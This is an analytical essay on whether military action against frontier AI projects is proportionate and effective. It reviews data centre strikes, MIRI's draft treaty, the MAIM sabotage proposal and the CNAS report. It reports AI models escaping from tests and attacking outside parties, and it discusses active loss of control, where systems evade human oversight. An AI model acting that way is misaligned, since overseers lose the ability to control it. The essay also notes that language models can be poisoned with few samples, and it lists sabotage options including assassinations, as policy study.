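# Whether Military Responses to Frontier AI Risks Are Proportionate and Effective

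## What a military response to AI risk is, and how it can be judged

A military response to AI risk is a state's use or threat of force, open or secret, to stop or slow an AI project that the state's leaders think is dangerous. More broadly, the term includes what armed forces and intelligence services do to protect AI projects at home. Proposals range from guarding domestic data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI, to bombing data centres in other countries.

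Events in 2026 have made the subject less hypothetical. In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, although Connor Martin expects those strikes to have little effect on the worldwide competition in AI (*Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Council on Foreign Relations). In August, Jacob Stokes, a former American national security official writing for the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommended that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI (*Superpowers and AGI*).

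### The technology

General-purpose AI is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many different tasks, such as writing text and code or operating a computer. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that several American developers openly aim to build AI at least that capable. Stokes assumes, without predicting, that AGI exists or is close, and works out what the United States and China might then do.

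Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* uses a definition better suited to military questions, under which the system must exceed human capabilities in every strategically important domain. A government would have reason to fear a rival's AI that was better than all human weapons designers and codebreakers, even if it could not write a good novel.

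Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also finds that recent gains came increasingly from later stages of training and from extra compute when the system is used, so a data centre stays valuable to its owner, and to an attacker, after the first long training run ends.

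Much of the argument about force depends on a physical difference between compute and weights. Compute stays where its owner built it. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) estimates that one site in Indiana, used by Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and a direct power draw of 751 megawatts. Nobody can hide or move a site that large. The weights are a file, which anyone with access can copy to another country.

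### Three dangers

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Writers differ on how severe the situation must be to count. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a strict definition from the *International AI Safety Report*, under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", to keep attention on catastrophes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a lower threshold, the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A good many malfunctions would meet that threshold, and hardly anyone would support a military strike over them, so the case for force needs the strict definition.

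It also needs active loss of control, in which a system works around or against human oversight. In the passive form, people hand over important decisions to AI because they trust it or because competitors have done so, and a military strike would have no target. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control as they define it. That judgement is now dated, because American companies' models have since escaped from tests and attacked outside parties, as TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* notes. Such an escape is still some way from a system that nobody can bring back under control.

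A different worry is that a rival state could gain a decisive advantage from AI that does exactly what its owners want. *Demonstrating Restraint* defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Some writers think that a country that alone had very powerful AI could gain such an advantage even over states with nuclear weapons. Whether this is technically possible is deeply uncertain, but officials in the lagging country may fear for its survival anyway. Stokes is more sceptical. He argues that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence by having it do particular valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and CNAS allows that this could fail. The case for an attack to prevent a rival's dominance therefore depends on forecasting both that the rival will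 build such AI and that it will be able to use it to dominate.

Another risk is that small groups, such as criminals or terrorists, use AI to break into computer systems or to make biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work still holds such people back. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and no one can recall them afterwards. Theft of the weights could have a similar result. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried that many AI laboratories still protect their weights about as well as a university or a start-up would.

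A state's choice of target depends on which of these risks it wants to address. A rival government has leaders who can respond to threats and large sites that a missile can reach. An AI project that is about to lose control of its system might belong to an ally or to a domestic company, where the government could send inspectors or police. A small group with a copied model may need little compute and can rent it, which leaves military planners without an obvious target.

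### The range of responses

The least violent response is for a state or company to guard its own data centres and harden them against attack, which harms nobody. *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, the Ukrainian version of an article by Stokel-Walker for Scientific American, describes screens around generators and ventilation units, overhead nets that obstruct aerial reconnaissance, and radar, cameras and radio sensors that detect drones. Stopping a drone is harder than detecting it, partly because aviation law generally forbids private operators to jam or shoot one down without official permission. Spare computing capacity elsewhere may help more than nets. When a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the hosting company MiroHost in September 2026, only about one in twenty customers was affected, because the company had reserved capacity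 in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia.

Espionage comes next. CNAS wants the United States to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China builds it first. Spying destroys nothing by itself, but every harsher measure depends on it because an attacker has to know which project is dangerous and where it is.

Covert sabotage is disruption that the attacker hopes to hide or deny. An insider might damage equipment, or an intruder might corrupt a rival's training data. Research described by Help Net Security found that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant regardless of the training set's size, so poisoning even a large model would take little effort. An open cyberattack can use the same skills, for instance to shut down cooling or power, but the attacker accepts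 that everyone will know who did it. Covert and open attacks may differ more in their political effects than in their technical ones, because a government finds it harder not to respond to a public attack.

An attack on chip supply works more slowly. Export controls, which forbid companies to sell advanced chips to a rival, are an economic measure, while a naval blockade of chip shipments or a strike on a chip factory would be military. Either kind of measure could matter a great deal to a country that cannot make its own chips. Yandex ran its supercomputers on American-designed Nvidia chips, and Martin thinks Russia will not be able to replace them easily. A chip shortage therefore makes the damage from a bomb last longer.

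The last type of response is a kinetic strike, which destroys things physically with missiles, bombs or drones. Martin argues that data centres are exposed to such strikes because they are large, fixed in place and made up of systems that depend on one another. The strikes on Amazon's buildings showed that dependence when they interrupted the power supply and set off fire suppression, and the water did further damage. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, compares the likely result to the Cold War, when each side kept lists of the other's airfields and missile silos. Stokes calls kinetic attack the most dangerous option and the last one, and thinks that cyber sabotage might not bring large-scale retaliation. TechRadar reported in a headline that he proposed bombing Chinese data centres, but in his own summary he recommends holding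 an exercise.

### Prevention, pre-emption and deterrence

A country launches a pre-emptive attack to forestall an enemy attack that it believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike of June 1967, when Egyptian forces were massing in the Sinai. A preventive attack is meant to stop a threat that may arise later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, before Iraq had any nuclear weapons. Most of the attacks discussed in connection with AI would be preventive, because the rival's system would be unfinished, or finished but not yet put to hostile use. *Demonstrating Restraint* treats the United States as the possible victim, arguing that a country's lead gives its adversaries a motive for preventive conflict, while CNAS considers it as the possible attacker.

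States can also try to get what they want without attacking. Deterrence by denial discourages an action by making it unlikely to succeed, as a heavy lock discourages a bicycle thief. Deterrence by punishment discourages an action by threatening retaliation, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when each promised to answer a nuclear attack with its own missiles. The retaliation need not be military. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the United States commit to responses such as economic sanctions if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. The best-known military proposal is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which great powers expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. It uses violent means but works largely by denial, since the project would fail before it achieved dominance.

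Both kinds of deterrence depend on a target that can notice a threat, weigh the consequences and change course. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) casts doubt on whether a highly capable AI outside human control would be such a target. Threats might still deter the people who build such a system before it escapes.

### Three meanings of "proportionate"

In the law on going to war, proportionality limits the use of force as a whole. A state that defends itself may use no more force than it needs to halt or repel the attack. In the law on the conduct of war, proportionality applies to each attack. Commanders must not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians and their property to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. In ordinary speech, a measure is proportionate if its benefits justify its drawbacks, and this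 comparison can include anything, such as the risk of a wider war or of human extinction.

The same strike can be proportionate in one sense and not in another. Suppose that a state at peace destroys an empty, half-built data centre abroad and kills nobody. The harm to civilians is small, but the attacker would struggle to present the strike as self-defence because the owner had attacked no one. Whether the strike was worth doing depends on how much time it gained and what the other side did next. The strikes on Yandex took place in a war already under way, so the difficulty lies more in the harm to civilians. They kept ordinary Russians from sending e-mail, making payments and finding their way around. Someone who calls an air strike proportionate because superintelligence might kill everyone is weighing benefits against harms, which is the ordinary sense of the word, and has not yet shown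 that the strike meets either legal limit.

### Judging a proposed attack

Whether an attack would work depends partly on whether the attacker can reach the target. Iran has hit data centres in the Gulf, but Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* notes that Iran cannot strike American soil by the same methods. It also depends on what the attacker knows about the target's progress, and CNAS warns that AGI might arrive without a distinct moment and without outsiders being able to observe it. Damage to a building is also a poor measure of damage to a project. Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore the data held only at two of the sites that Iran had hit, yet most of its customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or copies. An AI developer with copies of its weights and spare compute elsewhere might do the same.

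Even a successful attack would only delay a project, by the extra time it then needs to reach a given capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence could slow AI but is unlikely to halt it permanently. Better algorithms, better chips and methods for spreading training across many sites would eventually let developers advance without very large data centres. The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. A two-year delay is more useful if researchers learn to control AI or governments negotiate a treaty in that time than if the victim rebuilds underground.

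An assessment of a military response should also include how the attacked state might react. *Against racing to AGI* describes a state that wrongly believes its opponent is training the most advanced AI in a particular data centre and fires missiles at the data centre, risking nuclear escalation. Such a strike would risk war without slowing the opponent's project.

Any gain that remains must be compared with what less drastic measures would achieve, not only with doing nothing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Diplomacy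 is another alternative. In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

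## The proposals to use or threaten force

### An air strike to enforce a worldwide ban

In March 2023 TIME magazine published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky (2023) called on governments to shut down all large AI training runs and all large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI. Governments would cap the computing power that anyone may use for training and keep lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. He allowed no exceptions, even for armed forces. Governments would also track every GPU sold and sign agreements to prevent the banned work from moving abroad.

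Yudkowsky proposes air strikes against countries that stay outside those agreements. If intelligence services report that such a country is building a GPU cluster, he wants other governments to fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The strike could come before the country had trained a dangerous system or even switched the chips on. Striking this early has a practical advantage, because an unfinished site holds no weights that someone could have copied elsewhere, but it also means going to war over a building whose owner may have had harmless plans for it.

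Yudkowsky also asked diplomats to state openly that preventing human extinction from AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Under his proposal, allied nuclear powers would accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, goes further than he did. He proposed accepting a chance of war, which governments would presumably try to keep small, in return for a lower chance of extinction. The headline has some basis because he thinks further development leads to extinction, which would be a greater loss than a nuclear war that some people survive. A reader who doubts that forecast has no reason to accept the ranking. Vice made much the same objection, that he was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the war his policy might cause.

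Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated the forecast in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) open *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* with that claim, but their case does not depend on it. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable and would justify a worldwide halt. More people can agree with 10 per cent than with near-certainty, but the lower figure weakens the case for risking nuclear war, because the halt would then prevent only about a tenth as much expected harm while the war would be just as dangerous.

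### A treaty that permits attacks

The MIRI researchers published their draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council, and other states would join over time. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Runs of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing AI, but developers would have to train new models with much less computation than they already use. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

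Scher and colleagues want worldwide enforcement because they expect other developers to overtake anyone who stops. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A small country with enough chips could therefore undo the arrangement, and sanctions might not stop it.

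Article XII of the draft allows any member state to take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is carrying out, or about to begin, activities aimed at building or deploying superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits. These actions may target members or non-members, and may include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military action to destroy AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a state must first try gentler measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council.

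The draft requires an attacker to reduce harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The attacker may not seize territory permanently or use the operation to change another country's government. It must publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The attacks must end once the owner surrenders the chips or the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended.

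Members would also promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression. That promise would not bind non-members, and the most likely target is a country that refused to sign. Scher and colleagues base the right to attack on self-defence under the United Nations Charter, a claim that depends on how far international law lets a state act before anyone has attacked it.

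Article XII does not require a state to wait for permission to attack, and the Executive Council would review each attack only afterwards. If the Council found an attack unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it could impose extra monitoring on the attacker, demand its AI hardware, call for sanctions or even recommend Protective Actions against it. However, the Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and it would make several other decisions by consensus. If it also reviewed attacks by consensus, either country could block a finding against itself.

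Before resorting to force, a member that suspects a violation can demand an explanation. The accused state must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Council can also call an inspection, and the host country then has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines, hoping that worried governments would wait for a ruling before attacking. They concede that no treaty can prevent a state from acting when it believes its security is at stake.

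The words "aimed at" create a harder problem. Inspectors can estimate how many operations a training run used, and so whether it broke the limit, but they cannot tell from that number whether the developer was trying to build superintelligence. If a hospital consortium exceeded the limit to train a medical model, for example, it would violate the treaty, but it is less clear that Article XII would permit another state to bomb the computers. An attacker would have to infer the developer's purpose, probably from secret intelligence that other members could not check.

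A state that withdraws from the treaty can still be attacked if it works on superintelligence. It must also give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such terms are hard to enforce, noting that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and put up with the sanctions. They mention some non-violent ways to discourage withdrawal. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or members could use chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

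The draft also lets countries keep existing chips under supervision, so that people can keep the benefits of current AI. A country that broke the rules could therefore make quick progress, leaving little time for anyone to intervene, including by force. If the treaty instead required the destruction of all AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning because they expect monitoring to work.

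Monitoring will work only while dangerous projects remain large. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project would need only 1/243 as much after five years. A project that now needs a warehouse full of chips might then fit in an ordinary office building, where inspectors and bomber crews would struggle to find it. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, and members would interview and keep track of researchers who might do it in secret.

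Treaties of this kind usually leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it explicitly because they think it is central to compliance, and because a written clause can also set limits. They describe narrowly targeted air strikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. They also say governments do not yet have the political will to sign anything like their draft, so they outline a sequence of smaller steps, beginning with joint declarations and information sharing.

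### Sabotage to keep a balance

Unlike a ban that applies to every country, MAIM, the proposed balance of mutual sabotage, would let the great powers continue developing AI as long as none of them tries to get far ahead of the others. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They combined it with policies to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces with AI and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

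According to Delaney's account of the reasoning behind MAIM, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, so they watch one another's projects and sabotage the data centres or power supply of any state that appears to be racing ahead. A leading state that expects sabotage has less reason to race and may prefer to negotiate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare the arrangement to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The comparison is loose because nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that has already happened, while MAIM involves attacking a state that may not have harmed anyone yet.

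Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang envisage methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to possible kinetic strikes on data centres. Delaney draws partly on their paper and partly on his own thinking for a longer list, ordered by severity. It starts with cyberattacks on training runs, followed by untraceable sabotage, such as a foreign government secretly paying local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's grid connection. It then moves to frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes and, finally, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics of every kind across much of the continental United States. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before it. Because "sabotage" can cover such different acts, a person who supports MAIM because hackers might spoil a training run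 does not necessarily support assassinations.

MAIM contains a descriptive claim and a normative one, and Delaney finds that several critics have mixed them up. In the descriptive claim, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because a threatening project is relatively easy to sabotage. The normative claim is that governments should try to preserve this balance and make it more stable, because the safest likely way to reach superintelligence is for the United States and China to advance slowly together while each can still sabotage the other.

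Either claim could be true without the other. If American officials became convinced that China would sabotage any attempt to race ahead, they might show restraint, as the normative claim recommends, or they might put their data centres underground so that the sabotage would fail. Someone could also think that mutual sabotage would make the world safer but see little sign that any government has planned for it. Delaney notes that cyberattacks are already common, but that physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside present norms. Because the descriptive claim is about the present, it is easier to defend for cyberattacks than for physical attacks.

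To make the balance more stable, a government would have to do some things that look self-defeating. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, away from important military and civilian sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a larger war. They should also not give AI projects the highest grade of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what a project was doing and, if alarmed, disrupt it with software before they considered missiles. Governments would also need war plans for various MAIM scenarios, so that leaders had better options if they suddenly decided to halt a rival's project.

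Similar logic lay behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. Unlike missiles, AI can be stolen by an intruder. A project that lets Chinese spies in may let other thieves in too, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep AI from rogue actors. In principle a company could protect its model weights from criminals while leaving itself visible to a great power's intelligence service, but this would be hard to do, especially as criminals get better hacking tools.

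Delaney recommends nearly the opposite for a government that would rather win the race. It should harden its data centres, spread training across many sites and commit itself to severe retaliation against saboteurs. It should also try to convince China that it would not use superintelligence to crush it. Delaney recommends some measures to both camps, including research into how to verify an agreement to slow down. This research would help whether a government planned to enforce a pause with threats or hoped to avoid them.

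### Planning to stop one rival

Stokes's CNAS report covers AGI rather than superintelligence, and competition between only two countries. He considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. Each government's options change from phase to phase.

Only one of CNAS's nine recommendations for American policymakers, the exercise on stopping China, concerns intervention. Participants in such an exercise work through an invented crisis and see where their decisions lead. Stokes leaves open what would trigger an intervention and what means the United States would use, because participants would examine those questions. They could conclude that it should never intervene, or that it should use only cyberattacks. His other recommendations include holding diplomatic talks with China about AI, denying American technology to Chinese developers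 and protecting American society from the effects of AGI.

Many readers encountered the report differently. TechRadar's headline was about bombing, and an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents is titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), an intergovernmental body, states that such entries do not represent its official views. In a September newsletter, CNAS (2026) described the report much more drily, as a study of how AGI would affect competition between the two countries.

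The headlines still have a basis in the report's text. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* repeats a remark, which it credits to the website Futurism, that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". TechRadar quotes a passage about trying to sabotage "the leading state's AGI systems" by physical infiltration or cyberattack. The phrase "the leading state" suggests that Stokes was listing what either country might do if it fell behind, although the quotation alone is not enough to confirm this. Listing bombing as the most dangerous option does not amount to recommending it. TechRadar also wrongly claims that the report treats AGI as inevitable, when Stokes only assumes it.

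His remarks at an online event about the report came closer to military planning than the written recommendation did. According to Azernews, which relied on the *South China Morning Post*, he said that the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, should examine scenarios for disrupting Chinese work on AGI. He also wanted the United States to start assessing what intelligence it would need to justify increasingly aggressive measures. An exercise can end without anyone acting on it, but intelligence requirements determine what agencies collect, and agencies could later use the results to choose targets. This is still preparation for a decision that no one has made.

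Chinese commentators did not dwell on such distinctions. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, calls talk of attacking civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. It also warns that CNAS's ideas could become policy, pointing to the think tank's close links with officials in Washington. The commentary is weak evidence of what the Chinese government believes, but it does suggest that even a proposal to rehearse an attack could make Chinese leaders more suspicious and so complicate the diplomacy that Stokes recommends in the same report.

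Stokes's own account of China also gives the United States some reason to hesitate. He finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but, unlike in Silicon Valley, is not the AI community's guiding goal and might never become so. American planners could therefore spend years preparing to stop a Chinese AGI project and then find that China had put most of its effort into more ordinary uses of AI.

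The United States could achieve the aim that Stokes considers by disabling a Chinese project and continuing with its own. Yudkowsky would think this accomplished almost nothing, because he expects American superintelligence to be just as deadly as Chinese superintelligence. A supporter of MAIM might see it as an American bid for dominance, which China would have good reason to sabotage. If China reached AGI first, CNAS's advice to steal or copy the technology could well conflict with the MIRI draft, which forbids members to develop such systems. The four proposals should not be counted as support for a single policy, because someone could accept any one of them and consider another reckless.

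### The premises of the case for force

The proposals nevertheless rely on similar reasoning. Delaney reduces the descriptive claim of MAIM to three premises, with the United States as the leader in AI and China as the state that fears it. He notes that the two could swap roles, or that Russia could replace China. The first three premises below are his, worded slightly more generally. The last two are needed to get from a prediction about what states will do to the conclusion that they should do it.

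1. A threatened state expects to lose nearly all its power if a rival alone develops superintelligence. This is an empirical premise, and Delaney gives it a probability of about 70 per cent.
2. Expecting this, the threatened state attacks the rival's AI projects and delays them by at least six months. This is empirical, and Delaney puts it at about 60 per cent if the first premise holds.
3. The rival backs down and does not risk a world war. This is empirical, and Delaney puts it at about 60 per cent if the first two premises hold.
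4. People use the time gained to make superintelligence safer or to agree on who will control it. This is empirical.
5. The result is better than what would have happened without force, once the risk of war is counted. This is partly empirical and partly a judgement of value.

The first premise is about what a government believes, which may be wrong. Delaney counts China as having lost nearly all its power if the Communist Party is out of office or the country is no longer a great power. Chinese leaders could wrongly expect this and attack needlessly, or they could overlook a real danger until it was too late. Yudkowsky and the MIRI researchers fear human extinction, which threatens the state that builds superintelligence as much as its rivals. In the scenario Stokes wants to rehearse, the United States is the threatened state.

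Delaney multiplies his three probabilities to get about 25 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25). He justifies this by treating the premises as largely independent, but he does not need that assumption because his later probabilities are already conditional on the earlier premises. The figures are one analyst's judgements, so the product mainly shows that an argument can seem fairly plausible at each step and still probably fail as a whole.

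Delaney's 25 per cent is his estimate of the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months, but his stated conclusion is that the United States will not develop superintelligence unilaterally. The figure is probably too high for that conclusion, because an American project could lose six months and still finish first. It may be too low as an estimate of the chance that threats of sabotage restrain anyone at all, because his second premise counts only delays that result from actual attacks. If Chinese threats convinced the United States never to try to race, no attack would take place and the premise would be false, even though deterrence had worked.

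The value of a six-month delay also depends on what each author wants it to achieve. It might be enough for an American government that wanted only to reach AGI before China. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, and they think even five years might not be enough to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. If they are right, a single air strike would help very little unless a lasting ban followed it.

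Evidence alone cannot settle the final premise. To assess whether MAIM is desirable, Delaney compares three outcomes: a conflict over AI that becomes a nuclear war, a negotiated slowdown, and an unopposed American race to superintelligence. The value of a slowdown depends on the chance of solving alignment with the extra time and on how good a future shared between the United States and China would be. For a race, it depends on the chance of solving alignment without that time and on how good a future dominated by the United States would be.

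Whether sabotage is better than racing depends heavily on these judgements, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the chance of solving alignment is 50 per cent in a race and 70 per cent in a slowdown, that both futures would be equally good if it were solved, and that nuclear war and failed alignment are both worth zero. If sabotage always leads to either a slowdown or a nuclear war, it is the better policy only when the chance of war is below about 29 per cent. A person who thinks the shared future after a slowdown would be half as good as the American one after a race should reject sabotage even if it carried no risk of war, because 70 per cent of a half is less than 50 per cent. But if the two futures were equally good and the chance of solving alignment in a race were only 5 per cent, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view, sabotage would be the better policy until the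 chance of nuclear war reached about 93 per cent.

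## Strategic arguments on whether the threat of attack would deter

A threat of attack deters a government only if its leaders expect to do better by holding back than by carrying on. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, one of the MIRI researchers behind the draft treaty, lists seven conditions for this. It must be impossible to take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor that line and explain where it is. That state must also have the means and the will to attack. The threatened harm must exceed what the other side hopes to gain, and the other side's leaders must weigh harms against gains. His example is the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Washington does not say exactly how it would respond, but nobody could mistake a large-scale invasion for something else.

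Critics think that MAIM, in which great powers sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, meets few of these conditions. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered them in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden advances could start a conflict. But they blame this risk on the race to superintelligence, which they think would push states towards sabotage or war even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

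### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes MAIM as a deterrence regime resembling mutual assured destruction (MAD), and several critics start from that resemblance. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work. A nuclear launch is an unmistakable act, the victim can see the missiles coming, and it knows who sent them. Its own weapons will very probably survive the attack and reach their targets. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both governments understand all of this. They find that AI sabotage lacks an unmistakable trigger, good visibility, reliable attribution and a shared understanding. They are unsure whether a victim could still retaliate, whether attacks would succeed and whether the AI would stay under its owners' control.

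In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation makes the more basic criticism that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. During the Cold War, each superpower could still retaliate after a first strike, so neither could gain by attacking first, and a president who received an ambiguous warning could risk waiting. Under MAIM, each side's AI projects must remain vulnerable to a first strike, and each side must be ready to carry one out. A government that waits too long may find that its rival's new AI can block the attack, so it has a reason to act early.

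Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they drew the parallel with MAD to explain the idea, and that the case for MAIM does not depend on it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The attacker does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, because it acts before suffering one. The victim also does not need to know who attacked, because a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They also set a lower standard of success for MAIM than for MAD, which has had to help prevent nuclear war for many decades. MAIM would have to hold off dangerous projects only for some years, until governments could move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

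This answers the points about attribution and surviving weapons well. Uncertain attribution may even make sabotage more likely. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, notes that covert attacks are hard to deter with threats of punishment. But a secret attack is also a poor warning. A company whose training run fails for no obvious reason may blame a software fault or the wrong country, and it will not learn which of its activities the attacker wanted it to stop.

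Hendrycks and Khoja's reply does not answer Mazarr's objection, because they agree that MAIM relies on attacking first. Their comparison with Iran also leaves out the main danger, which is nuclear retaliation. Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response to an American attack, but China, Russia and the United States all have them.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

Satellites and spies can find large data centres and estimate how many chips they hold. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that such counts are a poor guide to how close a country is to superintelligence. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much as chips, and photographs don't show them. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which its Chinese developers built with much less money and infrastructure than leading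 American models required. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

An algorithm still has to run on chips, so with current methods no country could build superintelligence without hardware that others could find. But foreign intelligence services would struggle to judge from a distance how much that hardware could achieve. Even developers are often unsure, and Abecassis points out that they have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding weaknesses in software. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training, through further training or by connecting it to other tools.

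A state that threatens to attack dangerous AI projects could attack a harmless one or fail to notice a dangerous one in time. Arnold imagines American analysts who notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States then sabotages a harmless project and China retaliates. Alternatively, the analysts miss a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence before anyone reacts. If American leaders require more evidence before an attack, they reduce the risk of the first mistake but increase the risk of the second, and only better information reduces both.

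Arnold doubts that spies can find out how far a rival's AI has progressed. They would have to watch many companies, some of which work at several sites. He expects China to find this easier than the United States, because American companies have lax security and the Chinese government can watch its own citizens and companies more closely. Chinese developers publish many of their models, which partly offsets the American disadvantage. Either government might also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is. A spy who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal the rival's work, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft.

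Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want governments to develop ways to verify where chips are and to use AI to help inspect data centres, and they find early work on such methods promising. They note that, for now, security is so weak that well-resourced states can learn a great deal about most AI laboratories.

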